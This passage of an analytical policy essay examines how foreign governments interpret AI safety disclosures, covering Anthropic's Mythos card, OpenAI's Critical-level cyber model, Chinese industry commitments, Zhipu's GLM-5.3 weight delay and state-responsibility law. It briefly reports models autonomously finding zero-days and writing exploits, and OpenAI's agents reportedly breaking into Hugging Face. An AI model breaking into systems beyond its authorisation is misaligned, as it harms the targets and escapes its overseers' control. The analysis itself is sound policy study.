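Companies use their best models themselves before anyone else can. This worries foreign governments because a model that speeds up a company's own research may widen its home state's lead without the public seeing it. The Mythos card is more open about internal use than might be expected. Anthropic wrote that it was using the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less frequent human involvement than it had given earlier models. But the card came late for a government trying to follow a race in which capabilities change by the month. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic deployed an early version internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the card was published.

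The same card partly fills a second gap, since it describes a model that the company was not selling. The summary calls it the first card that Anthropic had published without making the model generally available. It shows that a developer can report on an unreleased model, which removes one excuse for silence. However, a foreign government cannot learn from it how many other unreleased models exist. A missing card is a bad sign for a released model, as the earlier arithmetic on system cards showed, but outsiders cannot notice that a card is missing for a model they do not know about.

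METR found that eleven of the twelve frameworks address weight security, meaning protection of the trained parameters against theft. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which weight security was the least fulfilled of AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments. A foreign government has good reason to care, because a stolen model has none of the restraints its developer described. That government may also be a suspected thief. CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the weights of the most advanced American models and rapidly adapt them to its own ends. A developer that published exactly how it guards its weights would help the government it was trying to keep out, so public documents are unlikely to show foreign governments how well the weights are protected.

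Government and military use is the most important omission for a foreign defence ministry. Some testing uses classified data. CSET notes that the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A public card can hardly reproduce results that depend on weapons secrets. Even the company may not know how armed forces use its model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

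### How a disclosure can alarm

A system card that describes a dangerous model and the company's caution in handling it can make a foreign government more worried, even as it raises the government's trust in the company. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that an American company has a model able to break into banks in the ministry's country, and a 50% chance that whoever controls such a model would hold back. If it treats the two questions as independent, it puts the chance of facing a capable and unrestrained rival at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The company then publishes a card and withholds the model. The ministry is now 95% sure of the capability and 60% confident of restraint, so the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, more than twice what it was before.

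The disclosure would have to raise the ministry's confidence in restraint to about 84% to leave the ministry no more worried than before. The costly delay in the earlier worked example would be just enough to do this, but not if the ministry suspected the delay was for publicity.

The Mythos disclosure gave plenty of evidence of the model's capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across virtually every major operating system and browser. It wrote working exploits for them without human guidance, and some runs cost under $50. The reassuring part was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. *Claude Mythos*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article on Chinese reactions,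 names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, none of which is Chinese. Chinese users would benefit when Apple or the Linux Foundation repaired shared software, but Chinese companies could not use Mythos to check their own.

OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026 was shorter and in one way more alarming. *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, models with "High" capability significantly increase existing risks, while "Critical" models present "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent", as quoted in METR's comparison. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, whatever its plans for release. Two days after publishing *Path to Astra*, OpenAI began a limited rollout in which the public version refuses advanced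 cyber requests and a small group of testers has access to the full capabilities.

OpenAI defined a threshold in advance and announced that a model had crossed it, which is close to what the Seoul commitments call for. A foreign government, however, reads that an American company has built a model with an unprecedented ability to attack computers and is letting a few chosen people use it. CSET argues that the public needs to know who has access to frontier capabilities, especially hacking, because they could help individuals concentrate power. Foreign governments have even more reason to ask, because an intelligence agency among those users would change what the announcement means to them.

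### How governments reacted to Mythos

Outside the United States, governments mostly treated the Mythos announcement as a warning. *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes unscheduled meetings in Britain involving the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre. India convened several ministries and gave instructions to protect the financial sector in advance. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said the parameters of a danger such as the Strait of Hormuz were clear, but with Mythos governments were facing the unknown.

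In The News International's *Global banking crisis ahead?*, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, calls Anthropic "a good example of a responsible company" but says that the model could be really bad in the wrong hands. She evidently believed in the company's restraint but was still worried.

Access to Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have mattered more than the text of its system card. Britain was the only country besides the United States with access in April, according to To Vima, and its minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of an upgrade in digital capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's own testing suggested a limit on the danger, since the institute reported that it could not say for certain whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. European Commission officials had met Anthropic at least three times without securing access. The EU is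 also a close US partner, so good relations with Washington do not explain the difference. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a republished CNBC report, revealed in July that even the US Federal Reserve, which had helped to summon bank chiefs for a warning about Mythos, had lacked access for at least three months.

There is much less evidence about China. To Vima reported on April 24 that neither Beijing nor Moscow had taken a public position, though analysts thought exclusion was causing great anxiety in both capitals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called Mythos China's second wake-up call, after ChatGPT. In August, weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that China privately feared the model. Reports of private fear are hard to check, but this one agrees with what Sheehan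 and the other analysts had expected.

The Chinese commentators translated by ChinaTalk were surprisingly ready to believe Anthropic. Few loudly doubted its claims about the model, even though Amodei's support for export controls has earned Claude the nickname "anti-China AI". One technology outlet, GeekPark, published a defence of the decision to withhold the model. These writers do not speak for the government. The foreign ministry's public response to Anthropic, in September, concerned a different matter. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes the ministry's anger at Amodei's call for Washington to curb Chinese AI as part of a global slowdown. The little evidence available suggests that the Mythos card did not reassure Beijing.

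Disclosure that alarms a foreign government can still be useful, because it makes the government less likely to discover a rival's capabilities through an attack. India's instructions to its financial sector are a sensible response to accurate information. CSET considers the alternative of Washington keeping frontier capabilities deliberately ambiguous to give officials time to prepare. It sees some case for this, at least temporarily, but warns that too much secrecy risks mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. If Anthropic had said nothing in April, foreign governments would have had no reason to start repairing their systems, and some would probably have heard rumours anyway. To Vima cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had apparently gained access to Mythos within weeks.

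### The pause that Anthropic took back

A foreign government can base plans on a company's promise only if the promise lasts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

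The condition rests on the company's main argument, which is that if one developer stops while others at the same level continue, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the developer that cared enough to stop has less influence over what happens next. CSET had described the same pressure, writing that companies may release models that cross their thresholds because competitors, including Chinese ones, might release similar models anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a collective slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these calls would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical and verifiable terms.

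Critics reply that the pledge mattered because it did not depend on what others did. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges, and argued that these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. But the same four companies are among the eight that METR credited in December 2025 with setting conditions for halting development. The other four are Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia, none of which was leading in building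 the most capable models.

Two months before version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues had warned that because several companies already measured risk relative to competitors, all of them could end up lowering their standards together. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who promises to hold his post whatever happens gives his partner a reason to stay. If each promises to stay only when the other does, both can leave without breaking their word. Two developers with conditional pledges can likewise continue past their own thresholds, each correctly pointing out that the other has not stopped.

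If the competitor in the new condition can be Chinese, every gain by a Chinese laboratory makes Anthropic less likely to pause. The company would show less restraint as its lead shrank, which is when a foreign government such as China's would most want it to slow down.

The change may also have broken the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds, with no exception for competition. But the commitments also allow companies' approaches to evolve if the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Anthropic made its change publicly, so it can claim to have respected that provision, even though it weakened the more important promise about thresholds.

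A pledge that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure gave a foreign government little assurance even while it stood, and it was better to learn this from a new version of the policy than from a broken promise in a crisis. Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports, and the "low" rating in the September card came from one of them, dated August 2026. These more frequent reports may help a government notice that an emergency is coming, but they are a poor substitute for the pledge in predicting what Anthropic will do in one.

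The policy took effect on the day that Anthropic reportedly began using the early Mythos Preview internally. The timing may be a coincidence, but a suspicious ministry would be unlikely to believe that. It would also have to keep rereading the policy, because it changes often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4.

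## The safety commitments of Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework, so foreign governments have far fewer policies to monitor from Chinese developers. However, seventeen Chinese companies signed separate domestic commitments in December 2024, and in August 2026 Zhipu withheld the trained parameters of a new model for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. How much Washington can learn from this depends on what the companies promised, whether they kept their promises and what they gave up to do so.

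### Who signed what

Zhipu, the first of the three to sign at Seoul, ranked third at the time among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

The domestic commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The alliance issued a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

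| Date | Commitments | Chinese companies that signed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul | Zhipu |
| Later | Seoul | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| December 2024 | Industry Alliance | 01.AI, 360, Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, MiniMax, SenseTime, Tencent, Volcano Engine (part of ByteDance), Zhipu |
| July 2025 | Industry Alliance, revised | Newcomers: Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo, ZTE |

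Foreign readers could easily misread the list of signatories in an unofficial English copy of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The copy calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and 01.AI "Zero One Everything", and lists MiniMax under the name of its Shanghai company, Xiyu. An official who searched the page for DeepSeek would wrongly conclude that it had not signed. The most important company actually missing from the list is Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

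DeepSeek's position since July 2025 is unclear. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese policy. Its *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five newcomers joined the original seventeen companies on the organisers' website, which would mean that DeepSeek is still listed. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. They could both be right if the website carried over the old names and DeepSeek did not sign the new text. The newcomers make phones, security software and telecoms equipment, and none is a leading developer of frontier models, so they would hardly make up for DeepSeek's absence.

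### How close the Alliance is to the state

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the Alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments and has since managed them. AI Frontiers describes the Alliance as part of CAICT. The commitments are voluntary and have no binding enforcement, but a Chinese company would probably hesitate to ignore a request from the ministry's think tank.

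An earlier case gives reason to take the Alliance seriously. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials drew up recommendations and an industry pledge on self-discipline. Singer writes that these formed the basis of China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in December 2024 could reasonably have expected its promises to become law within a few years.

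That expectation could make a signature either more informative or less. A company that takes on an obligation early has shown some willingness to bear it. But if the ministry wanted the signature and the obligation was coming anyway, careful and careless companies would both have signed, so a foreign government would have learned more about the ministry's plans than about any company.

The second round had a more prominent sponsor, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI institutes. At the July event, a National Development and Reform Commission official confirmed publicly for the first time that the association had government support. Three months later, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

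### The two texts compared

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, because some of the wording is identical. The two sets are most alike on testing and transparency and least alike on the promises that would stop a release. Singer also thinks the Chinese commitments fit Beijing's habit of launching a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, Beijing published its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration at Britain's Bletchley summit.

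| Subject | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Test models for severe threats | Have experts attack models before each release or update |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company carries it out | Disclose safety measures, and explain a model's capabilities, uses and limits |
| Thresholds | Set levels of intolerable risk and explain the choice | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
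| Stopping conditions | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | None |
| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | Adopt "appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encrypt data, run penetration tests, prepare for security incidents |

The Alliance's signatories promise more frequent red-teaming, but with different priorities. For large models, they prioritise testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A developer could test all of this thoroughly without checking whether its model helps people make a pathogen. The July 2025 revision dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots and added a promise to assess abuse in "high-risk scenarios". It did not define these scenarios, although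 the head of CAICT warned at the same event that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials.

The transparency clause is less demanding than it looks, because it lets companies inform the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements. Customers rarely read these documents, and foreign ministries read them even less. Yet the preamble states that "self-discipline commitments are key to earning the trust of the global community".

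The "baselines" are the nearest equivalent to thresholds, but signatories do not have to publish them, explain them or take any specific action when a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government was counting on AI for economic growth and wanted to show, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, that it would not overregulate.

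The omission that matters most to a foreign government is the stopping condition. If a company found a model dangerous, added some safeguards and a warning, and released it anyway, it could plausibly claim to have kept every promise in the Alliance's text, although the same release could break the central promise of the Seoul text.

### What the companies delivered

In January 2025 Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. By October he was a co-author, with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, of the AI Frontiers article, which found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed safety frameworks for five American developers and none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. (DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised to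 publish one.)

The situation has not visibly improved since, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu in July 2026. All twelve frameworks in METR's count came from the seventeen signatories outside China. The other five of those seventeen had not delivered one either, so the failure is not limited to China, and three Chinese companies are a small sample. But Zhipu has the least excuse, because it signed first and now builds models that it considers dangerous enough to delay.

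Whether signatories are keeping the Alliance's commitments is harder to judge because most of the evidence goes to CAICT. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) says that CAICT asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025, on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for testing, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. In July, the public got a website with brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these relatively generic, without detail on what any individual company does. As with the Seoul provision on sharing sensitive details, the home state may know a good deal that foreign governments do not.

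Some people inside the companies have noticed the gap. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba co-wrote an article in *Science* urging Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in demonstrating the safety of frontier systems. In October 2026, the newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. The company's cloud business had promised to set up specialised safety teams almost two years earlier.

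### Red lines from Shanghai

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework comes from a laboratory backed by the state. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
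- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

The framework uses two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development, deployment or both. This gives the framework a stopping condition, which the Alliance's commitments lack. The framework reflects what Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, calls the 45-degree law, under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

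An accompanying technical report assessed 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign, and found that none had crossed a red line. The lab used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, so British officials could interpret at least part of the method without converting it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the findings showed Chinese evaluations moving closer to British and American ones in both the risks studied and the methods used.

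All this is good evidence that some influential Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because the framework is only advice. Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek have not promised to stop at the Shanghai lab's red lines, and the lab cannot force them to.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that rates models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early account of the platform's results, argues that developers' self-assessments are not standardised or independently verified. It also reports that risk had risen sharply over the previous year. Risk ratings for GPT and Claude stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax jumped and later fell. Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour American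 companies over Chinese ones, so Washington should find these results more believable than the same results from an American laboratory.

Later results were worse. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from harder tests or different scoring in the new version. Even so, the results let foreign governments compare named developers, which they cannot do from the Alliance's 43 practices.

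### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on August 14, 2026. Zhipu publishes the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. This time the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

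The capability seems to have been real, though the scores are Zhipu's own. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to work out how to use a flaw, it scored 54.4%, more than twice its predecessor's 24.4%. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios notes that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

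Zhipu released the weights on August 28, as planned. The licence lets people run, modify and sell the model, with one extra condition. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that a company must pass a Zhipu security review if it sells access to the model as a service and its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review involves. The clause may have commercial uses, but it does little for security, because a criminal with a few rented servers could host the model without the approval that Microsoft would need.

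The delay differs from Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview because Zhipu's guardrails were temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploiting flaws. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. It also set the length of the delay before it knew the evaluation's results, and did not specify any result that would lead it to keep the weights private, as a real stopping condition would require.

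A foreign government may find the defensive part of the release as worrying as the offensive part. Zhipu found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, working with Tsinghua University, Qi An-Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu laboratory and other security teams. Some of the flaws could cause widespread crashes in Android, Windows and macOS. Zhipu was reporting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases as part of what it called responsible disclosure. Washington would want to know whether Microsoft and Apple learned of them before any Chinese intelligence agency. Beijing had similar reasons to worry when Anthropic gave Mythos to American partners.

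There is still a fair argument for open weights, because they help defenders whom American companies do not choose as partners. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the guardrails on American frontier models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its investigation, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu model. But attackers can also use open weights without a company's approval.

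### What the gestures cost

Signing the Seoul commitments was easy for Zhipu. Publishing risk thresholds would have been harder, especially because the company releases its model weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but a developer of open-weight models has to decide before release whether the model is safe enough. With a published threshold, everyone would know when to object. This may be why none of the three Chinese signatories has published one.

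If the ministry punished companies that broke the Alliance's commitments, those commitments would tie the companies' hands, in Fearon's sense. However, the ministry has announced no penalty, and foreign governments cannot see the reports that would reveal a breach.

Shanghai AI Lab could not recover the money it spent on research, but it was not a company giving up sales. Concordia AI's monitoring mainly hurts the developers that score badly, and they did not choose to send the signal. Concordia AI may also lose some goodwill among Chinese companies, which makes its findings more credible but is little evidence of the companies' own restraint.

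The GLM-5.3 delay was the only one of these gestures in which a Chinese company visibly held back a product, and even this delay cost the company little. 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* reports that Zhipu opened paid access for developers on August 19, at the previous model's price. Customers could therefore buy access to GLM-5.3 for the last nine of the fourteen days, but could not download it. An open release normally lets other companies host the model and compete on price, so the delay may even have increased Zhipu's revenue.

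Keeping the weights private permanently would have been much more expensive. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* reports that investors rewarded the previous open release in June 2026, when Zhipu's shares stood nearly 820% above their January listing price. Openness is a large part of what Zhipu offers. A company that cared only about growth could easily accept a two-week delay, but it would have been very unlikely to give up an open release altogether.

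### Zhipu and the Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers to the organisations it names. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments eight months earlier and the Alliance's commitments only weeks earlier, but neither prevented the listing.

The listing was also not a punishment for failing to publish a framework, because the Paris deadline was still a month away. AI Frontiers explains that the department generally justifies listings by an organisation's ties to foreign military activity. Neither set of commitments limits what a company may do for its country's armed forces, so Zhipu could have kept every promise and still given Washington the same reason to restrict it.

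One case cannot show that signing had no effect. Suppose an American official thinks signing is equally likely to cut a company's chance of being listed from 40% to 30% or to have no effect. After seeing a signatory listed, the official should lower the probability that signing helps from 50% only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 43%. The case rules out complete protection but is only weak evidence against a modest benefit. The officials who prepared the listing may also never have considered the commitments.

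The Beijing Academy of AI is a similar case. It helped to found the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, and in March the Commerce Department added the academy to the Entity List, where Zhipu was already listed. But prominent laboratories are more likely than obscure ones both to be invited to safety summits and to attract the Commerce Department's attention. Ignoring this could make safety work appear to increase the risk of a listing, when prominence explains both the safety work and the listing.

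The listing may have made later reassurance harder. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage such contact because the boundaries are unclear on a technical subject like AI. Joint testing is one of the few ways Zhipu could support its claims, and American researchers now have a reason to avoid it. Zhipu also has less to gain from pleasing Washington, unless American officials would consider a safety framework when reviewing the listing.

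The GLM-5.3 delay did not noticeably soften American policy either. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose a side in the AI competition. Those plans probably predated the release and so were not a response to it, but they suggest that a two-week delay was unlikely to change much.

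### Sincere or for show

The best case for the sincerity of Chinese companies starts with the different system they work under. They may reasonably think that a safety report should go to a ministry's think tank, in which case their lack of public frameworks does not show a lack of safety work. CAICT asked for details that a scheme meant only for show would not need, and the Alliance's previous pledge helped shape regulation. The companies' worries also match those of Chinese experts. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about open-source misuse and loss of control in a roadmap from China's most influential AI standards body. Zhipu also delayed releasing the weights of its best model, although the domestic commitments contained no stopping condition that required it to.

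A simpler, sceptical reading is that Chinese developers made promises that were easy to keep and avoided or ignored those that would have constrained them. The Seoul text set a deadline for publishing a specific document, which none of the three Chinese signatories published. The Alliance's text set no deadline and specified no document. Its revision added a promise to take part in global dialogue, which is easy to keep and useful to a government that wants influence over international rules. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety remains secondary to development and economic growth in Chinese policy. On this view, the commitments are mostly diplomacy, and the GLM-5.3 delay was useful advertising for a powerful model.

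The sceptics are right about the Seoul signatures. The three companies could easily have published a framework as vague as many Western ones, so their failure to do even that counts against them. The sceptics' case is weaker if they dismiss all Chinese safety work as being for show, because the Shanghai framework and Concordia AI's ratings contain unwelcome findings and real limits. However, those come from a state-backed laboratory and a safety organisation, and a foreign government still has little evidence of how Zhipu or DeepSeek would behave under pressure. It would learn far more if one of those two companies evaluated a finished model, found it too dangerous and withheld the weights.

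## Whether a company's pledge represents or binds its home state

Suppose Zhipu found a finished model too dangerous and permanently kept its weights private. American officials would have strong evidence about Zhipu, but they worry more about the Chinese government, which did not make the decision. They would have to ask whether the decision legally binds the Chinese state, whether it reveals Chinese policy, and whether the state could override it. The answers can differ, since a pledge that a ministry dictated may reveal much about policy without binding anyone. If a company makes a pledge against its government's wishes, the pledge may be sincere but last only until the government intervenes.

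### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The usual reference is the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. In its commentary, the Commission writes that international law could in theory hold a state responsible for the conduct of every person and company with its nationality. States are not held responsible this broadly, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. A state is normally responsible only for the conduct of its own organs and of those who act as its agents.

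In 1923, assassins in Greece killed the chairman and several members of a commission marking the country's border with Albania. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminals. By the same reasoning, a home state might be responsible for failing to control a dangerous developer, but its responsibility would be for that failure rather than for the developer's conduct.

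Under three of the articles, a company's conduct could count as the state's. Article 5 covers a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, typically a firm such as a private prison operator, when it acts in that capacity. State ownership is not enough, according to *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* by the Berne Union, an association of export credit insurers. A Chinese developer with state shareholders is therefore not exercising public authority when it promises to test its models, although it might be if a law let it decide which rival models could go on sale.

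Article 8 covers anyone who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but the threshold is high. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contra rebels, but not for everything the rebels did with it, because heavy subsidies did not prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. Cheap electricity and defence contracts would likewise not make a government responsible for a developer's conduct. If the government ordered the developer to withhold a particular model, it probably would be responsible for the withholding.

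Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of the state if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". Iran did this after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and Iran's leaders decided to continue the occupation. Approval alone is not enough. The Seoul commitments are still the companies' promises, although the British and South Korean governments announced them.

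A voluntary pledge normally fits none of these articles. More fundamentally, the articles determine who is responsible for breaking an obligation that a state already has, and they do not turn a company's promise into a new one. States take on obligations through treaties and occasionally through public declarations by their most senior officials. In 1974, for example, the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by statements from its president and his ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Anthropic's chief executive cannot make such a declaration for the United States. If Anthropic broke a safety pledge, China would have no legal claim against the United States unless the same act also broke one of the United States' own obligations.

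### How much of the signal reaches the state

A pledge with no legal force can still be evidence of policy. In the earlier worked example, a costly delay raised a foreign government's belief that a developer was restrained from 0.50 to 0.86. Its belief about the home state is an average over the two possibilities for the company:

P(state restrained) = P(company restrained) × P(state restrained | company restrained) + P(company unrestrained) × P(state restrained | company unrestrained)

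Suppose the delay bears on the state only through the company. The two conditional probabilities then stay as they were, and only the weights on them change, so

change in belief about the state = change in belief about the company × [P(state restrained | company restrained) − P(state restrained | company unrestrained)].

The difference in brackets, or the gap, is how much more likely the state is to be restrained when the company is than when it is not. If the state is restrained with probability 0.55 when the company is, and 0.45 when it is not, the gap is 0.1. The delay then raises the belief that the state is restrained from 0.50 to just under 0.54. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

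Even if the foreign government became completely certain that the company was restrained, its belief about the state would reach only 55% in one case and 80% in the other. Both are below the 91% threshold from the Stag Hunt in which misplaced trust means disaster. A company with a small gap could therefore barely change what a rival thinks of its government, however much it spent on proving its sincerity.

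Nobody has measured a real gap, but it should be larger where the same public pressure restrains both companies and officials, and smaller where companies set their own rules. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes American developers' safeguards as left to each firm's discretion, which suggests a small gap for the United States.

The assumption that the signal works only through the company will often be false. If a ministry ordered the delay, the delay is direct evidence about the state, and observers should learn more from it than the formula implies. If the company defied its government by delaying, observers should have more confidence in the company but may have less in the state.

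### What each state can make a company do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they know of it secret. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect lawful rights, and specialists disagree about how far a company could resist in practice. A foreign government cannot resolve this by observing how companies respond, because it would not see the requests. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 widened the definition of spying to include passing on documents and data related to national security, without closely defining them. A Chinese developer might therefore hesitate to give a foreign AI institute the details that would make its safety claims believable.

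The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work. In a private firm, the organisation has no general right to overrule the managers, but it gives the party a regular channel to them.

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. Courts have not decided whether the president could use it to make a developer strip safeguards from a model, which is a bigger demand than faster delivery of an existing product. American surveillance law can also compel communications providers to help collect intelligence on foreigners, usually in secret, so secret compulsion is a problem in both the United States and China.

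Procurement is Washington's most ordinary means of influencing AI companies. CNAS recommends that governments use their position as customers to demand safe and secure AI, but a defence ministry can use the same position to demand fewer restrictions.

Strong state control over a company makes its pledge better evidence of current state policy, since the state must at least have tolerated it, but also makes the pledge easier for the state to reverse. For example, the lack of a stopping condition in the Chinese industry commitments suggests that in 2024 the ministry behind them did not want companies to promise to stop. An American company's pledge is weaker evidence of US policy, but it may be harder for the US government to undo.

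### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

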